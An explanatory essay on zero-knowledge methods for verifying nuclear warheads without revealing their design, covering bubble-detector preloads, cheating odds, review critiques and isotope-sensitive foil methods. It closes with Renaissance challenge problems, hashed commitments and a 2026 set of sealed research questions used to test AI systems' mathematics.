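Suppose the host is lying and the cups contain 37 and 40 marbles. The host can prepare one bucket with 63 marbles and the other with 60, so that both end up with 100 if the inspector pairs the cups and buckets as the host hopes. If the inspector pairs them the other way, the buckets end up with 97 and 103, which reveals the lie.

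The warhead protocol uses neutrons instead of marbles. A generator fires fast neutrons, with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV), through the sealed container towards an array of detectors. Some materials stop more neutrons than others, so the detector counts form an image of the inside of the warhead, much like an X-ray. The host needs to hide this image, called a radiograph.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, originally proposed hiding the image with random numbers, and tested the idea only in simulations. The host would start each pair of detectors at the same random value. The detectors would roll over to zero after reaching their maximum, like the mileage counter in a car, but nobody had a detector that did this. Either reading alone would be meaningless, but the difference between the two would show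 whether the objects matched.

A year later, Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* described a version that used a real detector, the bubble detector. This is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of liquid that is hot enough to boil but hasn't. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The detector has no electronics to tamper with. Because the bubbles stay, the host can expose the detector to neutrons before the inspection, and the new bubbles will add to the old ones.

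With one template and one object to test, the inspection works like this:

1. The host and the inspector agree on a number, N_max. This is the count that a detector would reach during the inspection if there were nothing between it and the neutron source.
2. The host puts the template and the test object in sealed containers. The inspector chooses which way the containers should face and where to place the detectors.
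3. In private, the host works out how many counts each detector would record behind the template. It preloads two sets of detectors with the complement, meaning N_max minus that number, and covers them so that the inspector can't see the bubbles.
4. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with the template and which to use with the test object.
5. The host exposes both objects to the agreed quantity of neutrons, which each side monitors with its own equipment.
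6. They uncover the detectors and count the bubbles. If the objects match and the host was honest, every detector shows about N_max.

Suppose N_max is 5,000 and 1,800 counts would reach one detector through the template. The host preloads this detector with 3,200. Another detector sits behind a thinner part of the warhead and would record 4,100, so the host preloads it with 900. All the detectors finish at about 5,000, and the image is a uniform grey. The inspector sees what the detectors would have shown with no preload and no warhead present.

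An honest host doesn't need to hide the detectors after the measurement because they never held the secret image, so the inspector can check that they work by squeezing the bubbles back into droplets and exposing the detectors to neutrons again. An information barrier doesn't allow this check after the measurement.

### Why the preload has to be noisy

The readings will vary around 5,000 because neutrons arrive at random. Such counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. For an average of 5,000, this is about 71, or 1.4 per cent, so roughly two thirds of readings should fall between 4,929 and 5,071.

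This noise could give away the secret. Suppose the host could preload the detector with exactly 3,200 bubbles every time. The readings would still average 5,000, but they would lie too close together because only the 1,800 counts that came through the warhead would vary. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the standard deviation squared) equals the average, so the readings would have a variance of about 1,800 and a standard deviation of about 42. An inspector who measured the variance would learn how many neutrons had come through the warhead, typically to within about 10 per cent with 200 readings from the same position. The readings would be more spread out at the position where 4,100 counts came through. By comparing the spread at every position, the inspector could reconstruct the radiograph.

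The preload must therefore vary between detectors as well, with an average of 3,200 and a standard deviation of about 57. The variances of independent noise sources add, so the total variance is 3,200 plus 1,800, or 5,000. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the final readings have exactly the same distribution whatever the warhead's design. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) point out in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that the inspector could have drawn such numbers at random before the inspection began. This is the simulator argument from the theory of zero-knowledge proofs, applied to a physical measurement.

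Preloading the detectors with a neutron source automatically produces the right kind of noise, but the host must accurately know the template's average count at each position. Suppose the true average at one position is 1,800, but the host relies on a single radiograph that counts 1,842. It would then aim for a preload of 3,158, and the readings there would average 4,958 instead of 5,000. After many inspections, the inspector would notice the difference. The typical size of such errors depends on how many neutrons pass through the template, so the pattern of errors would reveal some information about the design. The host can reduce these errors by averaging many radiographs.

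The neutron exposure must also be correct. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, describes the extreme case of zero exposure time, in which the detectors show the preload, a complete negative of the secret image.

Hiding the image this way makes the test less sensitive. A direct measurement of 1,800 counts has a standard deviation of 42, but after the preload the inspector has to spot the same differences against a standard deviation of 71. The parties can compensate with a longer exposure or more detectors.

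### What happens if the host cheats

Suppose the test object is a fake that lets 2,300 counts through to its detector instead of 1,800. If the host honestly preloads both detectors with the 3,200 counts that suit the template, the detector behind the fake will finish at about 5,500 instead of 5,000. That is seven standard deviations too high, which practically never happens by chance.

The host can do better by preparing one detector for the template, with 3,200, and another for the fake, with 2,700. If the inspector pairs them as the host wants, both finish at 5,000 and the fake passes. If the inspector swaps them, the template's detector finishes at 4,500 and the fake's at 5,500. The host can't predict which pairing the inspector will choose, so it is caught half the time.

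It could also compromise and preload both with 2,950. The readings would then be about 4,750 and 5,250 whichever way the inspector paired them, each three and a half standard deviations from the expected value. The inspector would also have many other detectors to compare. If the fake were more like the template, noise might hide the difference at first, but it would become clear as the inspector repeated the test.

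A host that prepares one set of detectors for each object has a 1 in 2 chance of passing the first round, a 1 in 4 chance of passing two, and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. The inspector's confidence is therefore about 97 per cent after five rounds, provided the host prepares new detectors and the inspector makes a new random choice each round. The odds are the same as in Blum's protocol with locked boxes. But a computer can easily run Blum's protocol thousands of times, while each round here requires someone to prepare detectors and irradiate a nuclear warhead.

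Testing many objects together reduces the need to repeat the test. Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider a host that presents 25 objects along with the template. If one of the 25 is a fake, the host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to assign the one special preload to the fake rather than to any of the other 25 items. The host therefore has a 96 per cent chance of being caught in a single round.

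These figures apply when a mismatch between object and preload always shows up. The 2016 paper also allows for a probability, β, that the inspector misses it. Suppose there are ten objects, including the template, and β is 10 per cent. One of the host's best strategies is to submit nine fakes with nine matching preloads, plus one honest preload for the template. One time in ten, the inspector gives the honest preload to the template and the host escapes detection. In the other nine cases, the host has a 10 per cent chance of escaping. Its overall chance is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the risk of being caught may be enough to deter the host, and the inspector can reduce the host's chance of escaping by repeating the test.

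A host that is caught cheating may also reveal part of the warhead's design. When the preload and the object don't match, the image isn't uniform, and its light and dark areas show how the two differ. The protocol protects the design only if the host follows the rules, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

The same thing happens to an honest host that puts a container in the wrong position. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests a safeguard that works like a commitment. After the exposure, someone photographs the detectors on film without looking at them, and nobody develops the film yet. The host then examines the detectors in private. If they show only N_max and noise, the host hands them over, and the inspector develops the film to check that the host hasn't altered them. If something went wrong, the host can stop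 the inspection before the inspector sees the image.

### False alarms

A real warhead will occasionally fail the test by chance. Such a failure reveals nothing about its design, because the deviation is pure noise, but the inspector needs a rule for deciding when a failure means the object is fake. *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence* (Kütt, Philippe and colleagues, 2014) works out how many times to repeat the test.

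If a real warhead passes a single test 95 per cent of the time and a fake passes 5 per cent of the time, about five of 100 real warheads would fail the first test. The parties agree on stricter limits for the final verdict, such as rejecting at most 1 real warhead in 1,000 and accepting at most 1 fake in 100. The inspector keeps testing each object until it has passed or failed often enough to meet these limits, which takes an average of 3.2 tests per object. In one simulated inspection of 100 objects, three of them fake, the inspector found all three fakes after 312 tests.

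The number of tests rises steeply when fakes are harder to recognise. If a fake has a 50 per cent chance of passing a single test, the inspector needs about 18 tests per object to meet the same limits. The calculation also assumes that all errors are random. Repeating the test would not remove errors caused by a consistent equipment fault.

### Simulated fakes

How often a fake passes depends on how closely it resembles the real thing. Glaser and colleagues investigated this in 2012 with computer simulations of neutrons passing through various objects. They could distinguish a model of a warhead's plutonium core from one missing 800 grams of plutonium, and from ones with plutonium oxide or lead in place of the metal.

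Later simulations used the British Test Object, an unclassified ball about 19 centimetres across that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It has concentric layers of polystyrene, tungsten, aluminium, graphite and steel. It contains nearly 8 kilograms of tungsten but no nuclear material. In the simplest case, the cheating host replaced all the tungsten with lead. N_max was 1,000, and the inspector could use up to 367 detectors.

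The inspector squared the difference between each reading and N_max and took the average, which should be about 1,000 for a genuine object. Glaser and colleagues set the threshold so that 5 per cent of genuine objects would fail and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, the inspector then missed the fake less than 1 per cent of the time. The test doesn't use the detectors' positions, so the host could shuffle the detectors before handing them over. If normal manufacturing variation made the object differ slightly from the template, the inspector might notice the difference but wouldn't know where it was.

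Smaller changes are much harder to detect. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014, reported that simulated inspections could distinguish fakes very well. One of the cases was a ball missing 543 grams of tungsten, about 7 per cent of the total. If the host fills such a gap with lead, the difference is smaller because lead also stops neutrons. The 2014 INMM paper estimated that the inspector might need an N_max of 32,000 to catch a substitution of this size 95 per cent of the time. Noise as a share of the count shrinks only with the square root of the count, from 3.2 per cent at 1,000 counts to 0.6 per cent at 32,000. The inspector must therefore collect about 32 times as many counts to see differences a little less than a fifth as large.

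The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it uses only the neutrons that travel through the object to the array behind it. The full design also has detectors at the side, which pick up neutrons that scatter or come from fission inside the warhead. The side detectors are especially useful for detecting that someone has swapped one material for another.

A host might also replace weapon-grade plutonium with plutonium that is less suitable for weapons. The shape and element would be the same, but the mix of isotopes would differ. To detect this, Glaser and Goldston proposed adding a second beam of much slower neutrons. They simulated an 8-centimetre ball of plutonium in which the share of plutonium-239, the isotope most useful for weapons, fell from 93.7 to 81.2 per cent. Yan and Glaser concluded that both beams together would make it easier to tell such materials apart.

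### The experiment

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built the first working version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They represented the warhead with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged on a three-by-three grid. Steel stops more fast neutrons than aluminium, so different arrangements produced different radiographs. An aluminium hood covered the cubes, as a container would cover a real warhead. A row of seven bubble detectors stood behind the cubes, about 110 centimetres from the neutron source.

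In *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues reported an early run in which N_max was only 154. They compared the test to the cups and balls trick. A spectator should be able to tell whether the conjurer has moved the ball, but shouldn't find out where it is if he hasn't. They could detect large changes to the pattern, but when they replaced one steel cube with aluminium, single tests gave unclear results and they had to average five.

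Higher counts were difficult mainly because the researchers counted bubbles from photographs, in which some bubbles hid others. For the experiment they published in 2016, they kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles, corrected for the hidden ones, and added the counts from ten exposures, which gave an N_max of 1,191. They calculated the preloads from ten radiographs of the template, then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones.

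To score each test, they squared the difference between each detector's reading and N_max, divided the square by the variance expected from noise, and summed the results across the seven detectors. A matching object should score about 7 on average.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a matching object scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the template | 6.6 | 47 per cent |
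| Left and right swapped | 453.4 | below 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.7 | below 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.8 | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3 per cent |

The system easily detected a missing or extra cube, but an object with one steel cube replaced by aluminium was a borderline case. It would fail if the parties had agreed to reject any score that a genuine object would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, but pass if they had set the limit at 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests in such cases.

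For the matching pattern, the seven readings were scattered around N_max with no visible trace of the cubes. However, the noise was larger than in the ideal protocol, where the variance would have been 1,191. Philippe and colleagues predicted 2,964 and measured 2,646. Most of the excess came from calibrating the detectors. The rest, about 580, came from the limited number of radiographs used to prepare the preloads. This contribution equals the average count behind the template, so the noise depended slightly on the secret. Seven readings are far too few to extract the secret, but the dependence could matter in a long series of inspections, so Philippe and colleagues say the host should take more radiographs before preparing the preloads.

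The altered patterns did leave visible features in the readings, as the theory predicts. When left and right were swapped, for example, an inspector could have seen which detectors received too many neutrons and which too few, and inferred something about the original arrangement.

The experiment tested the measurement more thoroughly than the protocol around it. Philippe and colleagues preloaded every set of detectors for the template's true pattern, so they did not test the strategy in which a host prepares a special set for a fake and hopes the inspector pairs that set with the fake. They also used only one orientation and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material. Other groups have continued with different equipment. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs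 no neutron beam because it records the radiation that the object itself gives off.

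## What have tests and reviews of warhead protocols shown?

*Nature* published the Princeton group's protocol in June 2014. On 3 September, a panel met at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque for a tabletop exercise, in which reviewers talk through an inspection without equipment. Most of the panel worked at Sandia, on radiation detectors, cryptography or arms control. Panel member Duncan MacArthur, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had already looked for flaws in the protocol at an exercise the Princeton group organised.

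Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) report in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the panel liked letting the inspector choose at the last minute which preloaded detectors to use with which object. Because the choice is random, the inspector can be confident without watching the measurement or seeing the preloads. The inspector also doesn't need to keep custody of the preloads, because a host that tampers with them still can't predict which object they will be paired with.

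However, the panel thought the analogy with cryptography soon breaks down. A wrong answer in Blum's protocol proves that the prover is cheating, but a real warhead can fail a measurement by chance. Repeating the measurement would reduce such errors, but each one could take from tens of minutes to hours, and the panel doubted that anyone would do more than a few tens per object.

Cryptographers assume that the prover wants to pass, but a host might fail on purpose, as a threat or to leave others unsure. The panel cited Saddam Hussein, who said he had wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons. The host and the inspector might also want to convince other countries that they aren't colluding. A zero-knowledge proof can't do this, because its record convinces only the verifier.

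### The template problem

The protocol shows that objects match each other, but not that any of them is a warhead. If the host presents 500 empty containers and leaves the detectors without a preload, every detector will finish at N_max and every container will pass. The inspector therefore needs at least one object known to be genuine. The panel saw no way to avoid this requirement, and Glaser and Goldston agree that their method needs "golden warheads".

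The template also has to be present at every inspection. Many other template systems compare each object with a stored measurement, so the parties can put the original warhead away. Marleau and colleagues point out that the Princeton protocol compares physical objects, so the parties must guard an actual warhead between inspections, perhaps for years, to assure the inspector that nobody has swapped it and the host that nobody has looked inside. The panel asked whether a protocol could instead compare current objects with the template as it was when it entered the treaty, but left the question open.

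The usual proposal for finding a template is to take a warhead from a deployed missile. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes how this might work. Inspectors and hosts make an unannounced visit to a missile base, pick a weapon at random, seal it, and travel with it to a facility where they can take it apart. The inspector accepts the weapon as genuine because a state that relies on its missiles to deter attack is unlikely to arm them with dummies.

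An inspector might still worry that the host had installed a fake in advance. The Sandia panel suggested picking several missiles at random and comparing their warheads. If they all match, either all of them are genuine or all of them are fake. If half of the host's missiles carry identical fakes, five random picks will all be fakes about 1 time in 32. If only a tenth carry them, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. To be confident of passing, the host would have to put fakes on nearly all its missiles of that type, which would make them useless for deterrence.

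This remedy still relies on the seals and on joint custody after the selection. It also needs a separate template for each warhead design, and it doesn't help with a design that exists only in storage. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) consider the problem unsolved and say a complete solution would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

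Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, have tried to do without a template. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* proposes training a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise warheads. A neutron source causes fission in the warhead's uranium-235, and the resulting neutrons pass through a plastic wall to an array of bubble detectors. The wall has 400 holes, and the host fills 60 per cent of them with plastic rods in a secret pattern. The wall scrambles the image, which would otherwise show that the warhead contains a ball of uranium, but the network can still learn to recognise whether there is enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

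In the simulations, the fakes included a warhead with its uranium-235 content reduced from about 96 per cent to 49 per cent, and one missing 4 of its 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Lyu and colleagues say that the network could distinguish these from real warheads, but they give no error rate. They also tested loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead, and the network accepted them as a real warhead. They count this as a success because it suggests that the network does not use the secret design. But it also means that a host could pass the inspection with loose uranium and keep the warhead. The method needs no template because it goes back to checking attributes, and it requires both sides to trust a computer program.

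### Alignment, failed tests and the Princeton group's answers

An honest host can still leak a warhead's design by placing the warhead slightly out of position. The edges of its components then appear as extra counts on one side and missing counts on the other. A very small error might be invisible in one inspection, but if the host repeats it each time, an inspector who keeps the counts can add them up over many inspections and recover part of the image. Small errors in the neutron exposure can leak information in the same way.

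The panel also expected inspectors to want proof that the equipment rejects fakes, since the host might have rigged it to pass everything. The inspector could bring an object that should fail, but a failed test reveals part of the preload, and the panel had no solution to this.

To limit accidental leaks, the panel suggested shuffling the detectors before counting the bubbles, but it wasn't sure this would be enough, since the spread of the counts might still reveal something. The host could also check the results before handing them over, but this would weaken the test, because a cheating host could withhold the results whenever the inspector chose a pairing that would expose the cheating.

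In a March 2015 talk at Los Alamos, Glaser and Goldston presented two ways to let the host check first. One was the undeveloped film described earlier. The other was to divide the detectors into two shares. The host examines one share in private and, if it shows only noise, lets the inspector read the other.

Neither method stops a cheating host from cancelling an inspection that is going badly and blaming a misplaced container. The parties could limit cancellations, since a careful, honest host would rarely need one, while a host with one fake and one matching preload would need to cancel about half of its inspections. If the host decides how to divide the detectors, it could also keep the ones that would expose the fake.

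The Princeton group had a better answer to the burden of repetition. The panel had asked what would happen if the host presented ten objects and ten sets of preloads at once, which the inspector could pair in more than 3.6 million ways. The batch calculation described earlier, by Philippe and colleagues, showed that one round can be enough to catch a single fake. On trust in the equipment, Goldston told an American Physical Society newsletter that the two sides should develop it together, so that each would know what to look for when the equipment arrived.

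### Scrambling the measurement with a secret foil

Fast neutrons are poor for distinguishing isotopes of the same element, so a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed methods that identify isotopes directly. The host protects the warhead's design by putting a piece of material in the beam and keeping the material's exact composition secret.

The earlier method uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which each isotope absorbs photons at specific energies and then emits photons of its own. A beam of photons passes through the warhead, whose isotopes absorb some of the photons at those energies. The remaining photons hit a foil that contains the same isotopes and cause it to emit photons at those energies. Thick lead shields the detectors from the warhead, so they measure only photons from the foil.

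Suppose the detectors record 40 photons a minute at an energy that uranium-238 absorbs. With nothing in the way, the foil might give off 100 a minute, which would mean the warhead lets 40 per cent through, or it might give off 50, which would mean the warhead lets 80 per cent through. The inspector can't tell which without knowing how much uranium is in the foil. But if another object also produces a count of 40 a minute with the same foil, it must let the same share through.

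Vavrek and colleagues tested this at MIT on a stand-in for a warhead, 3 millimetres of depleted uranium between two layers of plastic. For the fake, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area. They also tested a version with twice as much uranium, and fakes of it in which lead replaced all or half of the uranium. Each measurement took about an hour.

The fakes made entirely with lead differed from their templates by between 7.9 and 10.7 standard deviations, and the half-lead fake differed by 4.6. A genuine object differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam varied from day to day. A limit of 3 standard deviations would have classified them all correctly. The half-lead fake would have passed with a limit of 5, which Vavrek and colleagues suggest if avoiding false alarms matters most.

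Real warheads are thicker and contain isotopes that give weaker signals, so measuring many designs with the same equipment would take hundreds or thousands of times longer. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could detect a complete lead substitution in 15 to 20 minutes for one uranium design. The hardest plutonium design they considered would take about 5 hours.

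An inspector might learn more than the host intended. Each isotope produces several peaks, and each peak gives an equation relating the warhead to the foil. With some simplifying assumptions, there may be enough equations to solve for the amount of material in the warhead. The host can prevent this by placing plates of the same material next to the warhead, so the inspector learns only the total. The experiment omitted these plates because they would have weakened the signal. Vavrek and colleagues also say someone needs to check whether the background between the peaks reveals anything.

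The later method uses slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at particular energies. An accelerator produces short pulses of neutrons, and the time each neutron takes to reach the detector shows its energy. The host puts a secret filter in the beam along with the object. Engel and Danagoulian tested this on a cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten in a 9 to 1 ratio. The two metals stood in for the two main isotopes of weapon-grade plutonium. Each measurement took about five minutes.

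The test easily rejected cylinders with ratios of 5 to 5 and 1 to 9. A box with the same layers as the cylinder was harder to detect because it looked identical when the beam came from the front. The test accepted the box from that angle but rejected it when it was turned by 45 or 90 degrees. An honest copy of the cylinder passed from all three angles. The host has to use a new filter for each angle, or the inspector could compare the measurements and work out the shape.

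Turning the object doesn't catch every fake. Two hollow balls of different sizes but equal wall thickness would look the same from every angle if the beam always went through the centre. Engel and Danagoulian therefore suggest also moving the object sideways at random. The method also requires removing the plutonium core from the warhead, because the surrounding explosive could block all but about one in a thousand slow neutrons.

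The inspector can estimate the combined contents of the core and the filter, which gives an upper limit for the core. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that a filter containing 1.8 kilograms of plutonium would make this limit almost useless, because the core could contain anything from no plutonium to much more than the amount needed for a chain reaction. The measurement might also reveal that the core contains an unexpected element, unless the host adds that element to the filter.

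### What counts as physical zero-knowledge

Neither foil method is strictly zero-knowledge. In the ideal Princeton protocol, the inspector knows in advance that a successful test will give N_max plus noise. A foil measurement gives a spectrum that depends partly on the warhead and that the inspector couldn't have predicted. Even an upper limit on the amount of plutonium is new information. Engel and Danagoulian say they aim to protect most of the useful information, but not necessarily all of it.

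Philippe, Barak and Glaser formally defined this distinction. A physical proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if every object with the required property produces observations with exactly the same probability distribution. A weaker version, statistical zero-knowledge, requires only that no statistical test can tell the distributions apart, which allows for small differences between objects made from the same blueprint.

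*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) gave the first formal treatment of physical zero-knowledge proofs. The prover's advantage in a physical proof is control over access to the object, rather than the witness it would hold in a digital proof. The measurement itself establishes the property, so the host doesn't need to know any secret about the warhead, and the proof is not a proof of knowledge.

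Mathematics can't stop a verifier from trying to break open a container, so the definition protects the prover only against verifiers who want to avoid getting caught. Fisch and colleagues also separate each protocol into a logical layer and a physical layer. In the logical layer, they replace every physical step with an ideal version, such as a sealed bin that alerts everyone if someone forces it open. They can then prove that the protocol is secure. The proof applies to a real inspection only if the equipment behaves like the ideal version, which someone has to establish by experiment.

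This analysis found a leak in an early version of the marble protocol, in which the host started each bucket with a random number of marbles. Suppose the starting number is between 0 and 999. If the inspector counts 40 marbles at the end, the cup can't have held more than 40. Most totals reveal nothing, but after enough repetitions the inspector would learn the secret.

Fisch and colleagues fixed this with a second pair of buckets, each containing exactly 1,000 more marbles than each bucket in the first pair. The host uses whichever pair will finish between 1,000 and 1,999, and destroys the other. Every total in that range is then equally likely, whatever the cups contain.

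Another advantage of random starting numbers is that the inspector can check them. If the host prepares 50 sets of buckets, the inspector can open 49 and use the last. A cheating host must guess both which set will remain and how the inspector will pair its buckets with the cups, so it succeeds 1 time in 100. An inspector couldn't have done this check in the Princeton experiment because the preloads were negatives of the secret image. But the fix requires the host to set each detector to an exact number, and the bubble detectors in the experiment were too noisy for that.

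Fisch, Freund and Naor (2015) acknowledged in *Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits* that the 2014 framework had no equivalent, for physical objects, of the general result for statements in NP. The framework did not explain how to prove an arbitrary physical property, so the designers of an inspection had to find a protocol for the property they cared about.

### An instrument without digital logic

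The MIT experiments recorded detailed spectra with digital electronics. This brought back the main problem with information barriers, since a modern chip contains millions of parts too small to check with X-rays. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, May 2026) described an instrument that uses the slow-neutron method and contains no digital chips or software. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart.

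The instrument counts only neutrons that arrive within a chosen period after each pulse. A capacitor starts charging when the pulse ends, so its voltage shows how much time has passed. The circuit starts passing detector signals when the voltage reaches one preset level and stops when it reaches a second. A row of lights displays the total in binary. Only 15 components handle the signals that the inspector isn't supposed to see.

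The inspector gets two neutron counts. The first covers 4 microseconds when the neutrons reaching the detector have energies that uranium-235 strongly absorbs. The second covers a period when they have energies that neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 strongly absorbs. Dividing the first count by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 increases. The second count prevents the host from imitating uranium-235 with a material that blocks neutrons of all energies.

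Kowitt and colleagues tested the instrument at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A thin foil of highly enriched uranium stood in for the genuine object, a plate of depleted uranium for the fake, and strips of less enriched uranium for the secret filter. The ratio was 0.372 for the genuine object and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of six standard deviations. Counting took about three hours for the genuine object and a little over an hour for the fake.

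The result excludes one day of measurements on which the neutron generator was unstable. Kowitt and colleagues corrected that day's data using a digital instrument, which gave ratios of 0.382 and 0.465, a difference of about 3.6 standard deviations. They plan to make the correction with analogue parts in future.

The instrument has not yet been tested with plutonium or with a fake that has the right materials in the wrong shape. Someone could also tamper with a component before it arrives, or with the detector, the power supply or the neutron generator. As one safeguard, the inspector could supply ten copies of the instrument and let the host choose eight to take apart. If the inspector has rigged two of them, the chance that the host takes neither apart is 1 in 45. The instrument doesn't make the method zero-knowledge, because the ratio still depends on the warhead and the filter, but two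 counts reveal far less than a full spectrum.

No treaty has used any of these protocols. New START, which limited the strategic weapons the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. American and European laboratories have practised parts of the process, such as sealing and tracking weapons. More than 25 states belong to the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which is developing tools for future agreements. Vavrek and colleagues say that nuclear weapons laboratories would still have to assess any protocol's usefulness and security, since universities can't test classified designs.

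## What does solving a challenge problem prove about an AI?

Demonstrating mathematical skill is easier than inspecting a warhead, which requires sealed containers, radiation detectors and a template that both sides trust. For mathematical skill, a correct answer to a challenge problem can be enough. A challenge problem is one chosen before the test, with an answer that is hard to find but easy to check.

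In Renaissance Italy, a university mathematician's pay and reappointment depended on contests in which two rivals set each other challenge problems, according to the MAA (Mathematical Association of America), so a secret method was valuable. Scipione dal Ferro of Bologna could solve cubic equations of the form x³ + px = q, but he never published the rule. In 1535 his pupil Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of arithmetic in Venice. Each man wrote thirty problems and left them under seal with a notary. They had forty or fifty days to answer, and the History News Network adds that the loser owed a dinner for every problem he failed to solve.

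All thirty of Fior's problems required solving dal Ferro's type of cubic. One was to find a number that gives 5 when added to its own cube. Tartaglia describes the contest in letters and dialogues translated in *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, on the online archive MacTutor. Fior expected him to fail because a respected textbook said that no general rule was possible. But Tartaglia had just found the rule himself, and he solved all thirty problems in two hours. He won without showing the rule to anyone, but his average of four minutes per problem would be hard to explain without one. Friedrich Katscher dates the discovery to 12 February, and the History News Network dates the exchange of problems to 22 February. If both dates are right, Tartaglia had the rule before he saw the problems.

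Tartaglia made his own thirty problems all different. He said he wanted to show that his skill did not rest on one or two private discoveries. Fior's skill apparently rested on a single discovery, which his teacher had made. If both lists had contained only cubics, Fior might have looked like Tartaglia's equal.

Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, later asked for the problems together with their solutions. Tartaglia refused, because Cardano would understand the rule as soon as he saw one solved case. The exact answer to the problem above shows why:

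x = ∛(√(25/4 + 1/27) + 5/2) − ∛(√(25/4 + 1/27) − 5/2)

In the exact answer, 5/2 is half of the 5 in the question, and 25/4 is the square of 5/2. A good mathematician could work out most of the rule from there. The decimal answer, about 1.516, reveals nothing about the rule, and anyone can check it, since 1.516 cubed is about 3.484 and adding 1.516 gives 5. Tartaglia told Cardano the rule in 1539, after Cardano swore never to publish it, but Cardano published it in 1545.

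### Publish, seal or prove

Someone who solves a challenge problem can publish the answer, publish a hash of it and reveal the answer later, or prove in zero knowledge that they have it.

Publishing an answer works well when the answer does not reveal the method. As with Tartaglia's decimal, anyone can check the factors of a large number, in this case by multiplying them together, but the digits do not show how the solver found them. A mathematical proof, however, consists of the reasoning that settles the question, so a solver who publishes it can hide only how they came up with it.

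Cardano used a physical version of the second method. He sent Tartaglia two questions and gave the messenger the solutions separately, to be handed over only after Tartaglia had returned his own. That way, Tartaglia could not read Cardano's solutions and claim them as his own. A hash does the same job without a messenger, but as with any commitment, a sceptic has no reason to believe the claim until the solver reveals the solution.

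Short answers also make it possible to cheat. If the question is whether a statement is true, a solver who doesn't know can publish a hash of "yes" in one place and a hash of "no" in another, then later open only the correct one. Ten such questions would take 1,024 hashes, one for each possible set of answers, which a computer can easily produce. To prevent this, the parties can require each solver to register a single hash in one public place, or to hash a full proof instead of just the answer.

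The third method, Blum's idea of proving a theorem in secret, has become more practical because mathematicians now write some proofs in a form that a computer can check line by line. In a simple system, every line is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines. If one line is "A" and another is "if A then B", a later line may be "B". The prover can hide such a proof as follows.

1. The two parties agree on the theorem, the axioms, the rules and a maximum length, such as 10,000 lines.
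2. The prover pads its proof to exactly 10,000 lines by repeating an axiom at the start. It commits to every line, and to the numbers of the earlier lines that each one relies on.
3. The prover shows in zero-knowledge that every line obeys the rules and that the last line is the theorem.

The third step is possible because a computer can store each line as a number and turn each rule into equations between numbers, the form a zkSNARK needs. zkPi, a system from 2024, used this approach for proofs written in Lean, a widely used proof checker. The prover could also run an ordinary proof checker inside a zkVM, with the theorem as a public input and the proof as a secret one.

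*Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting* (2025) describes completely checking a formal proof as very slow, and sketches a faster check that is correct only with high probability but can be combined with existing zero-knowledge tools. The verifier also loses some certainty, because a formal proof is unconditional evidence, while *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2023) describes a zero-knowledge proof as overwhelming statistical evidence that rests on cryptography. The equations may also fail to match the rules they are meant to represent. If a programmer forgot to require that each line of a proof rely only on earlier ones, a prover could "prove" a false theorem with circular reasoning.

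### Research questions with sealed answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research to find out what AI systems could do without an expert's help. They had solved every question, usually in five pages or less, but had not previously put the answers online (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They posted the answers in encrypted form, then released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

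The sealed answers belonged to the examiners, not to the AI systems or their owners. Once they were opened, outsiders could confirm that the examiners had solved the problems in advance. Because a question may have several correct proofs, the answers could not serve as a marking key, and an expert still had to read each attempt.

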